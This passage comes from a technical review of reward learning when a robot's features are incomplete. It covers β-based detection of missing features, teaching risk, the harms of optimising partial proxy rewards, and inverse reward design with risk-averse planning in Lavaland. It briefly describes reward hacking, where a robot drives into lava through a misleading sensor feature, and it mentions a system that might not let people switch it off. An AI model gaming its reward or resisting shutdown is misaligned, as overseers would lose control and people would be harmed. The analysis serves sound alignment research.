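The main experiment compared the new rule with the usual one, which keeps β fixed. Another 12 participants, 10 of them with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm in four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants first saw the faulty motion and the motion they were supposed to teach. Each then used both rules, in random order and without knowing how the rules worked.

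The researchers measured how far the robot's motion ended up from the desired one in its feature totals:

| | Robot has the relevant feature | Robot lacks the relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Error in feature totals | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

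In one example, the robot's only feature was distance to the table, and the person kept pushing the cup upright. Each push also changed that distance a little, so a robot with a fixed β kept adjusting the feature's weight, and the arm swung up and down. With an estimated β, the weight hardly changed and the motion stayed smooth.

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not report that the robot completed the task better or understood them better. This would be expected, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing without giving it the feature it needs to learn the right one. The evidence is also limited. The 2020 paper reports the same experiments with corrections as the 2018 paper, the objects stayed in the same places throughout, and the robot's reference values came from the same kinds of pushes that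 it later had to evaluate.

### The same idea in shared control

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, applied the method to a robot arm that assists the person steering it. The robot has a list of possible goals, such as reaching for a particular object, each with its own reward. It guesses the person's goal and adds its own movements towards it. If the person's goal is not on the list, the robot pulls the arm towards the wrong one. Here the robot lacks a whole reward instead of one feature, but it likewise has to judge whether any reward it has can explain the person's input.

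Zurek and colleagues simulated motion towards an unlisted goal to show how misleading a robot's belief can be. The robot's belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to nearly 1, while β stayed low for all of them. This happens because the belief compares the listed goals only with each other. If a person's motion has a probability of one in a million under one of two listed goals and one in a billion under the other, the robot's belief in the first is 99.9 per cent, even though both explain the motion very poorly.

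The system gives the person a share of control equal to 1/β̂ for the most likely goal, or full control if β̂ is below 1. Eleven people, most with technical backgrounds, tested it by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. When the robot had the right goal on its list, the system did no worse than a standard method that fixes β at 1 and helps more as the arm approaches the predicted goal. On two tasks not on the list, reaching a new goal and pouring from a cup, people made smaller errors (p = 0.005) and pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) than with the standard method. Most of this benefit came from the robot interfering less, since performance was about the same as with no help. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could add it to its list, and steering then took less effort than it did without help.

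### Missed gaps and false alarms

Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their method to be that a wrong feature set can still explain the input fairly well, so the robot mistakes a missing feature for slight carelessness by the user. One example is the participants who avoided both their own bodies and the laptop. The problem gets worse as the robot's model becomes more flexible. Suppose the laptop is always on the desk and never on the kitchen table, and the engineer gives the robot separate features for length on the desk and length on the kitchen table. A positive weight on desk length and an equal negative weight on kitchen length now fit the pooled choices exactly. The choices no longer look noisy, but the robot will go wrong as soon as somebody takes the laptop into the kitchen. The only remedy Bobu and colleagues see is more varied input, which makes it less likely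 that one wrong reward can explain all of it.

β can also be low when no feature is missing but the model of how people behave is wrong, and the method cannot distinguish the two cases. β is 0 for a user who flips a coin between the two routes, and also for the careful user whose choices are half with a laptop and half without. Repeating a question would separate these two users, but it would not help with a consistent departure from the model, such as most participants' habit of lowering the cup gradually. Zurek and colleagues report a similar limit, that a very unsteady operator performing a familiar task can look like someone attempting a new one.

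The threshold for a low β is also hard to set, because β has no universal scale. If the engineer measures length in hundredths of a unit, β in the two-route example falls from 1 to 0.01 even though the user's choices are the same. Bobu and colleagues recommend using a few simulated demonstrations to set the threshold for each task. For corrections, calibration requires labelled pushes from real people, and they had no way to automate it. Another setting, which controls how much unexplained pushes may vary, effectively turns the detection off if it is too high or too low.

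### Whether people notice the gap

*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019) tested whether users notice when a robot cannot learn what they are teaching. In the study, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. For some participants, the character had no feature for shape, so it could not learn the rule for the outer ring.

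Participants taught the character twice, first without feedback and then with it. With feedback, the character moved to the bin it predicted before each object went into the correct one. Without feedback, participants teaching the character that lacked the shape feature overestimated how well it understood the outer-ring rule. Feedback made their estimates significantly more accurate, but they also gave more examples because they kept trying to teach a rule the character couldn't learn before giving up.

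When the shape feature was missing, the character's final performance was also significantly worse with feedback than without it. Huang and colleagues do not explain the drop in detail, but misattributed weights are a plausible cause. The learner would have had to change its weights on distance and other features to fit each extra example of sorting by shape, as in the two-route example, so extra effort from the teacher can make the model worse. Practice or fatigue may also have contributed, because the feedback round always came second.

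### Later methods of detection

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), when β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for feature traces, which are motions that teach it the missing feature. The method can therefore miss gaps and raise false alarms. If another feature happens to explain the correction, β stays high and the robot never asks.

Research from 2026 has mostly developed other kinds of detection instead of testing the original one further. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues replace the single β with one for each feature. This helps to find known features that the demonstrations give little information about, but it cannot reveal a feature that is missing from the set. Their later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, found that a false alarm in that setting can make the robot perform worse. When the program wrongly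 flagged a feature it had learned well from the demonstrations, it discarded what it had learned about that feature, and performance stayed worse until the person's answers had replaced the lost information.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* does not use β. Instead, the person says what is wrong, and a language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" can reveal a missing laptop feature after one motion, even if every earlier choice was consistent with a preference for long routes. This method does not need varied data, but the person must put the reason into words, and the language model must correctly identify whether the robot already has a feature for it.

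## How much performance an incomplete reward can lose

A robot with a missing feature can still perform well. The robot in the two-route example chose the correct route while the laptop stayed in place. How much performance a robot can lose depends on how strongly the user cares about the missing feature and how much the robot's behaviour can change it. Researchers have worked out the possible loss for a learner that imitates a person and for a system that optimises a fixed reward.

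### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied a learner that cannot observe everything its teacher cares about. The true reward of a state s is w*·φ(s), where φ(s) lists all the relevant features and the true weight vector w* has length 1. The learner observes only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that Haug and colleagues call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case A deletes some features, but it can also combine them, for instance by replacing several features with their sum.

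Some changes in the features make no difference to what the learner sees. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, and together they form the *kernel* of A. The *teaching risk* ρ is the most true reward that a change of length 1 inside the kernel can add:

ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

This is also the length of the part of w* in the kernel. It is 0 if the learner observes everything that affects the reward, and 1 if it observes none of it.

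Suppose w* = (0.6, 0.8). If the learner cannot see the second feature, the kernel consists of changes in that feature alone, and the teaching risk is 0.8. If it cannot see the first feature, the risk is 0.6. A learner that sees only the sum of the two features cannot detect a trade of one for the other. Such a trade of length 1, (−0.71, 0.71), adds only 0.14 to the reward, so the risk is 0.14 and the sum captures nearly everything that affects the reward. For a teacher with weights (0.6, −0.8), the same worldview has a risk of 0.99.

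In the two-route example, the user's weights were −1 for length and −4 for passing the laptop. Scaled to a unit vector, they are −0.24 and −0.97, so a robot that sees only length has a teaching risk of 0.97. This number depends on the units. If the engineer measured length in tens of units, its weight would be −10 and the risk would fall to 0.37, even though the robot would still lack the same feature. Teaching risks are therefore comparable only when the features use the same scales.

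Haug and colleagues use the risk to bound how much worse than the teacher the learner can do. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations, as the learner sees them, are within ε of the teacher's. Then

gap in true reward < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π).

The first term covers errors in what the learner can see. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any change perpendicular to the kernel. If A shrinks a feature to a tenth of its size, σ(A) is 0.1, and a mismatch of 0.01 in the learner's view can be a real mismatch of 0.1. The second term covers what the learner cannot see. μ(Π) is the set of feature expectations that policies can produce, and its diameter is the greatest distance between any two of them. The hidden part of the mismatch cannot exceed this diameter, and each unit of it changes the true reward by at most ρ.

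If the learner sees every feature at full size, σ(A) is 1 and ρ is 0, so the bound reduces to ε, as in Abbeel and Ng's result. Suppose instead that w* = (0.6, 0.8), the second feature is hidden, and policies can produce any total between 0 and 10 for each feature. The possible totals form a square with a diameter of 14.1, so with ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 + 0.8 × 14.1 = 11.4. The largest possible gap is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.1. The bound is higher because it uses the square's diagonal as the maximum hidden mismatch, but a mismatch in the second feature alone can be no longer than one side.

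### Why a perfect demonstration can mislead

A learner that is missing a feature may learn less well from an optimal demonstration than from a mediocre one. Haug and colleagues show this with five cells in a row, which have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before rescaling. An agent starts in a random cell and must step left or right each turn. Each cell has its own feature, but the learner sees only the feature for the middle cell. Since that cell has a reward of 0, the reward weights w* lie entirely in the kernel and the teaching risk is 1.

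An optimal teacher walks to the right-hand end of the row and then alternates between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 per step. The learner measures only how often and how early the teacher passes through the middle. Because the row is symmetrical, a policy that walks to the left-hand end and alternates between the two cells there matches these visits exactly. The learner therefore cannot determine which policy to copy, even though the left-hand one earns −0.75 per step.

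Suppose the teacher instead walks to the middle and alternates between it and the cell to its right, for an average of 0.25. The only other deterministic policy that matches this one alternates between the middle and the cell to its left, for an average of −0.25, so the worst result is much less bad than before. This demonstration improves only the worst case, because a learner that picked at random between the matching policies would average zero after either demonstration.

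A missing feature can also make an optimal teacher look suboptimal. The teacher gives up some of the visible features to gain more of the hidden ones, and the learner sees only the loss. Haug and colleagues prove that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, an optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. A low β is meant to detect this kind of misfit. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, which roughly means that the agent can always make slightly different trade-offs. The two-route robot had no such options, so a positive weight on length could make the safe route look optimal.

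A further theorem bounds how suboptimal the teacher can look. For at least one reward the learner can represent, the optimal policy scores at most diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1 − ρ²) below the best policy for that reward, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The teacher therefore looks nearly optimal when the risk ρ is low. The fraction ρ/√(1 − ρ²) is 0.1 when ρ is 0.1, 0.75 when ρ is 0.6, and 1.33 when ρ is 0.8.

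### Choosing which feature to teach

Demonstrations cannot reduce the teaching risk, because they leave the learner's worldview unchanged. Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher add features, which for a robot could mean installing a sensor. In each round of their algorithm, TRGREEDY, the teacher chooses from a fixed list of teachable features and adds the one that lowers the risk most. The learner then trains a new policy to match the teacher's feature expectations as it now sees them. The list has to be limited, because a teacher who could add any feature would add the true reward, w*·φ(s), and bring the risk to zero in one step.

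The researchers tested the idea on grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, divided into 100 blocks with one feature each. They gave learners random worldviews with 1 to 100 dimensions and had them imitate an optimal teacher. The learners' results varied less as the teaching risk fell, but many learners did well even at fairly high risk, so the researchers call their bound overly conservative in general. High risk did the least harm when later rewards counted almost as much as early ones, because an agent with plenty of time can do well if it knows of one good place, even a distant one.

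In 100 further trials on a smaller grid, with a few valuable blocks and a few harmful ones, TRGREEDY usually began by teaching the feature for one of these blocks. The researchers then compared it with two other ways of choosing from 70 random features, again averaging over 100 trials. It did significantly better than choosing at random, but slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training with every candidate feature and picks the one with the best result. That method takes far longer to run and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

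TRGREEDY requires the teacher to know both w* and A. An engineer who has left out a feature by mistake knows neither the feature nor its weight, and the robot cannot calculate its own teaching risk either. The method suits an expert who knows the reward and wants to pass it on, and Haug and colleagues hope eventually to use it to teach people. The main lesson for an engineer is that a missing feature with a large weight deserves attention before several with small ones.

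### Optimising a partial reward

Demonstrations restrain a system that imitates them to some extent, but a system that optimises a fixed reward has no such restraint. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with L attributes, where a person's true utility can be any continuous function that rises with every attribute. Limited resources rule out having a great deal of everything, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer writes a proxy reward that includes only J of the L attributes, for the same reasons that people write incomplete contracts.

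If the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If one were still above that value, the system could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy's value, so the state could not have been the proxy's maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, with all floors set at zero.

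| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

On this path the system passes through the best possible state, worth 20, and keeps going. The last step adds 0.3 to the proxy and subtracts 2.7 from true utility. The proxy rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculations, every pair of attributes chosen for the proxy eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

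### When harm is certain

Driving some attributes to their floors is not always harmful, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when it must be. The condition is that, for every u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the floors, and have a true utility of at least u is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction from a state in this set therefore either exceeds the available resources or lowers true utility below u. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for every partial proxy and every level of utility, a low enough floor on any unmentioned attribute guarantees that optimisation ends at or below that level.

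The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) with two attributes, x and y. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so x cannot exceed 4.32 however low y goes. With a floor of 0 on y, the system ends with x at 4.25 and a true utility of 4.25. With a floor of −10, x rises only to 4.32 and true utility falls to −5.68. Lowering the floor further adds almost nothing to x and reduces true utility without limit.

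A linear budget breaks the condition. For example, the recommender's attributes might have to add up to at most 20, in place of the limit on their squares. The system again starts at (2, 2, 6, 7), with a utility of 17, and maximises revenue plus engagement. With floors at zero, it can reach (10, 10, 0, 0), which has a utility of 20, the highest possible. If diversity and well-being could fall to −100, it would reach (110, 110, −100, −100), also with a utility of 20. Lowering one attribute by one unit lets another rise by one unit, so these trades never reduce total utility.

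Without compactness, harm is possible but no longer certain. If the designer counted well-being double under the same linear budget, the start would be worth 24 and the end, with floors at zero, 20. The trade usually turns bad because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained by spending a small amount of resources on it. If utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, the condition holds when each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows, and the cost of one more unit never drops below some fixed positive amount.

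### Objections to the model

Neth points out that real floors may not be low enough. In his two-attribute system, optimising x with a floor of zero reduces utility from 6 to 4.25 if the system starts at x = y = 3, but raises it slightly if the system starts at x = y = 2, where utility is 4. He also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm even when utility has one. Passing x + y through a sigmoid keeps utility between 0 and 1, which violates the condition, but it doesn't change the ranking of states, so the proxy still leads to the same poor state.

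Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute that the proxy omits is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Optimising the proxy must then end in a loss. The condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. It narrowly fails in the recommender example, because a system with no diversity could still reach 17.3, above the starting value of 17, by dividing the budget equally among the other three attributes. Optimising the proxy still lowers the value to 14.1, because the proxy also omits well-being.

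A more practical objection is that attributes do not always compete for resources. The coffee robot without a laptop feature gains nothing by choosing motion C, over the keyboard, so it may happen to choose motion D, beside it. But even slight competition rules this out. If passing over the laptop shortens the path by a centimetre, a robot that minimises path length will pass over it every time, and a better optimiser will find more such savings.

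The theorems also describe what happens in the limit, but real systems often stop earlier. In the table, a system that stopped when the proxy reached 13 would have raised true utility from 17 to 18.6. Because the proxy never falls, stopping in time requires other information. Neth suggests that people could halt a system once they notice things getting worse, even if they can't measure by how much. This works only if they notice in time and the system lets them switch it off. NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but its meta-review records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

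Haug and colleagues' analysis of teaching risk assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and leaves other rewards to future work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't require linearity, but it does require a continuous utility that increases with each attribute. An engineer would therefore have to redefine a quantity with an ideal level, such as the speed of the arm, as closeness to that level.

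A reward can still lead to bad outcomes when it includes every attribute the person cares about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a proxy leads to a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible attribute values are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst of these states. In their example, a restaurant's AI system optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely.

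This loss can be large. In the recommender example, optimizing a proxy that gives revenue a weight of 100 and the other three attributes a weight of 1 leaves revenue near 10, each of the others near 0.1, and true utility at 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that left out two attributes. But the theorem shows only that such proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. Better weights would fix this proxy, but a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement cannot make the system protect well-being, whatever its weights.

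### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing any unmentioned attribute. If the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the recommender, diversity stays at 6 and well-being at 7, which leaves room to raise revenue and engagement to 2.7 each. True utility rises from 17 to 18.5 and cannot fall. But the system has to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers try to do this with impact penalties, which discourage changes to the world in general.

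The other remedy is for a person to update the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacts, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers unmentioned attributes only when doing so raises the proxy. If the proxy then includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. In the first step in the table, revenue and engagement were the right attributes to optimise because, at their starting value of 2, they had a sensitivity of 0.25, compared with 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for well-being. The person has to change the proxy before the ranking of sensitivities changes, which limits how fast the system may act.

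Combining the remedies reaches the best state. In each round, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others constant. In the recommender, the first round trades well-being for revenue and brings both to 5.5, for a true utility of 19.0. The second round does the same with diversity and engagement, bringing both to 4.5 and true utility to 19.9. Two more rounds bring all four attributes to 5 and true utility to 20.

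Neth objects that this procedure requires someone to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A full measurement in every round is unrealistic, but a person may be able to tell which neglected attribute most urgently needs attention without being able to write down a complete utility function. For example, noticing that the recommendations have become monotonous is much easier than specifying how much diversity is worth.

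### How much information a safe reward needs

The recommender's final utility of 14.1 is 5.9 below the best possible state but only 2.9 below the starting utility of 17. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparisons with the best possible outcome cannot separate a disappointing system from a harmful one. They use two other reference points. The *baseline value* is what the person would get if nobody deployed the system. The *orthogonal value* is the worth of a very simple course of events unrelated to the person's preferences, which in Minecraft could be a world containing only air. They measure a catastrophe by how far performance falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. If we take the unrelated outcome to be the state where all four of the recommender's attributes are zero, the fall from 17 to 14.1 covers about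 a sixth of that distance.

Earlier in 2026, the same three researchers asked how much information about a person's preferences a reward must contain before a highly capable system can safely optimise it. In their analysis, which does not use attributes or budgets, the designer fixes a proxy reward before the system learns about its environment. The proxy is defined over outcomes, which are complete histories of what the system observes. The system then works out which outcomes it can bring about and maximises the proxy. The proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward for the system's expected true reward to reach a chosen safety threshold.

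Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome for which this chance is highest. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the reward of an outcome chosen without any knowledge of the person's preferences. If the threshold is 0.5 and that reward is 0.001, D is about 4 bits, and if p is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. The bound divides D by p because any one safe outcome a designer describes will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to describe about 1/p of them before one is likely to be possible. By comparison, ten feature weights stored at 32 bits each hold 320 bits, plus whatever the choice of features conveys.

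The analysis also supports limited optimisation. Suppose a system is penalised for straying from the best behaviour available without information about the person's preferences. Under mild conditions, some proxy and some strength of penalty will give a better result than that uninformed behaviour, however few bits the designer can supply. Simple or random behaviour is safe in this model because the danger comes from optimising competently.

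The large numbers depend on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. Features provide that information. For example, a feature for spills on the laptop covers every history in which the laptop gets wet. The researchers extend their result to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that p could remain tiny if the outcomes within a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems wrong for the coffee robot. The group of outcomes in which the coffee arrives and the laptop stays dry includes countless slightly different motions, and the robot can nearly always carry out one of them, so p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The bound remains a serious obstacle for open-ended tasks, where nobody can describe in advance a group of outcomes that is both safe and reliably attainable.

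## Inverse reward design

Designers usually test a reward in a few environments before they release a robot. A reward that passes those tests is good evidence of what the designer wants in those environments, but weak evidence about anything they did not contain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based inverse reward design (IRD) on this difference. A robot that uses IRD treats the written reward only as evidence about its goal.

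"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off grass where possible. She tests it on a map of grass and dirt and does not consider lava. After deployment, the robot finds lava in its way. If it follows her reward exactly as written, its route depends on whatever value the reward happens to give lava, and it may drive into it.

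### The problem and its inverse

Inverse reward design starts from the *reward design problem*, which Singh, Lewis and Barto formalised in 2010. The problem has four parts: the true reward, an environment, a set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and a model of how the robot will behave under each proxy. The designer knows the true reward only implicitly, and looks for a proxy that leads to behaviour that scores well under the true reward.

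IRD solves the inverse of this problem. The robot is given the designer's proxy, the training environment and a set of candidate true rewards, and it infers how probable each candidate is. To make this inference possible, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the more true reward its resulting behaviour earns in the training environment. They assume nothing about how the proxy performs in other environments.

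"Inverse Reward Design" compares the robot's inference to the way people interpret language. Someone told that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot likewise considers which other rewards the designer could have written.

Let w̃ be the weights of the proxy, w a candidate for the true weights, and φ̃ the feature expectations of a robot that optimises the proxy in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes this proxy is then

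P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

This is the noisily rational model again, but the options are now proxy rewards, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing them. The normaliser Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, each with its own feature expectations φ. The robot updates its belief about the true weights by multiplying P(w̃ | w) by the prior probability of w and rescaling. Jeon and colleagues point out that a proxy reward can then be treated as the same kind of evidence as a demonstration or a comparison, so a robot that receives more than one of these can multiply their likelihoods.

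For a worked example, suppose Alice's training map has two routes to the target. The dirt path takes 6 steps, and a shortcut takes 4 steps, 2 of them on grass. Each step costs 1. Her proxy sends the robot along the dirt path. The robot considers two possible grass weights, 0 and −3:

| Grass weight | Value of dirt path | Value of shortcut | Probability of a proxy that leads to the path |
|---|---|---|---|
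| 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 |
| −3 | −6 | −10 | 0.98 |

The last column assumes that β = 1 and that half of the proxies Alice could have written lead to each route. If the robot started with even odds, it now gives the weight of −3 a probability of 89 per cent.

The dirt path contains no grass, so exp(w·φ̃) equals e⁻⁶ for both candidates. They differ only in the normaliser, because they assign different values to the shortcut, which Alice could have made the robot take but did not.

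### Two ways to approximate the normaliser

With two routes, the normaliser is easy to calculate. In general, it is an integral over infinitely many proxies, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

One approach is to draw a limited number of proxies at random, plan with each, and add up the results. The researchers found that it helped to include the candidate w among the proxies, which guarantees that the sum covers at least one behaviour that is good under w.

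The other approximation adds up trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w·Φ(τ)))^β, summed over all trajectories τ.

With this normaliser, the formula becomes the one Ziebart and colleagues use for IRL. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment and records the resulting feature expectations. It then runs ordinary IRL as if Alice had demonstrated this behaviour β times. The better a designer it assumes Alice to be, the larger β is.

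On Alice's map, each pretend demonstration of the dirt path multiplies the odds in favour of the −3 grass weight by about 8.2. With β = 3, the odds reach 559 to 1, while the exact IRD formula gives 404 to 1. Both methods favour the same weight with roughly the same strength, so IRD is mathematically close to IRL. They differ mainly in what the person provides.

### The lava case

Suppose the robot also considers three lava weights, −10, 0 and +10 per cell, and gives them equal probability. The training map has no lava, so the lava total is zero whichever proxy Alice writes. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of the normaliser. Her proxy is equally likely under all three weights, so each keeps its prior probability of one third. A robot that took the proxy literally would be certain of the lava weight Alice wrote, or of the default if she wrote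 none.

Learning from demonstrations has the same problem. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) describes a robot that learns terrain weights from demonstrations that include no water. A maximum-likelihood method leaves the water weight at its initial value, and the robot fails to avoid water in the test environment.

Uncertainty does not change the robot's route unless its planner uses it. Suppose the straight route on a new map takes 4 steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes 7:

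| Lava weight | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −7 |
| 0 | −4 | −7 |
| +10 | +6 | −7 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −7 |
| Worst of the three | −14 | −7 |

A robot that maximises its average reward drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that the lava weight was 0. With linear rewards, such a robot always ignores its uncertainty in this way, because a trajectory's expected reward equals its reward under the average weights. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine IRD with *risk-averse planning*, in which the robot samples sets of weights from its belief and chooses the trajectory whose lowest reward across those samples is highest.

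Average planning ignores lava here because the three prior weights cancel out. If the prior leaned towards negative values for unfamiliar terrain, average planning would also take the detour, but the caution would then come from whoever chose the prior and not from the inference.

### Experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. The robot's features differed between four conditions:

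| Condition | Features | What changes at test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Lava appears for the first time |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | Lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain | Lava produces unfamiliar numbers |
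| Classifier features | The output of a classifier for grass, dirt and target | The classifier has no category for lava |

The reward-hacking condition tests features that always occur together on the training maps. Both sensors always identify targets correctly there, so the proxy can reward targets seen by either one with the same result. At test, a robot that relies on the wrong sensor drives into the lava to collect the reward. IRD gives similar probabilities to rewards that rely on either sensor, so worst-case planning sends the robot to a target that both sensors detect.

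In the two conditions with terrain indicators, the researchers drew the proxies at random. In the other two, the proxy gave a reward of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For raw observations, they sampled 1,000 examples of these three terrains and fitted a linear function to predict the reward from the 50 numbers. For classifier features, they applied the three values directly to the classifier's output. They then measured how often the robot entered at least one lava cell.

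IRD with worst-case planning avoided lava much more reliably than optimising the proxy literally. The results with raw observations were similar to those with terrain indicators, even though the robot had no feature for lava.

All methods did worse with classifier features. The literal robot did worse because the classifier labels each cell separately, so there is a good chance that it mistakes at least one lava cell for a target, which then attracts the robot. IRD's difficulty was that its candidate rewards were linear, while the proxy's behaviour came from plans on terrain labelled by the classifier, and those labels are a nonlinear transformation of the observations. IRD had to find a linear reward that reproduced this behaviour and also determine how uncertain that reward was. With raw observations the proxy was itself linear, so finding such a reward was much easier.

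These experiments involved no human designers, and everything new the robot encountered was harmful. They show that the method works when its assumptions hold, in a small world where the robot can solve every planning problem.

### Doubt about a weight, and missing features

In the side-effects condition, Alice has forgotten about lava, but the robot has a feature for it. Her error is therefore a wrong weight on that feature, and IRD corrects it by making the robot uncertain about the weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume the robot has an indicator for terrain nobody planned for.

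The raw-observation condition is closer to the case of a missing feature. None of the 50 numbers stands for lava on its own, but lava produces a different pattern from the other terrains, so some weighted sums of the numbers penalise it. Training gives the robot no basis for choosing between those sums and others that ignore lava. IRD can therefore make the robot uncertain about something nobody named, provided that the robot's measurements capture it and the candidate rewards can express it.

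Without those conditions, IRD cannot help. In the researchers' example, a robot sees terrain as red, green and blue values. Targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow on a screen is red plus green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the three values, a target must be worth as much as lava and grass together. If a target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, lava is worth 1.2. Every candidate reward that makes grass bad makes lava better than a target, so even worst-case planning sends the robot into the lava.

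The coffee robot without a laptop feature is in a similar position. Every candidate reward function gives the same reward to motion C, which passes over the keyboard, and motion D, which passes beside it, so a cautious planner has no disagreement to act on.

A robot can also become confident when its hypothesis space is too small, so low uncertainty does not show that the feature set is adequate. In a simulation in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the true reward included interactions between features, such as one feature multiplied by another. When the learner wrongly assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features, its uncertainty became low, but it performed badly in new environments.

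IRD also relies on the designer's testing. Suppose there was a laptop on the training table, the robot carried the cup over it while optimizing the proxy, and the engineer accepted this because nothing spilled. IRD would count the result as evidence that carrying coffee over a laptop is fine. The participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment often wrote rewards that failed even in the environment they were designing for. A lower β only partly allows for this, because it models mistakes as independent and random, whereas people who judge each state in isolation all err in the same direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to future work.

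### The zero point of a feature

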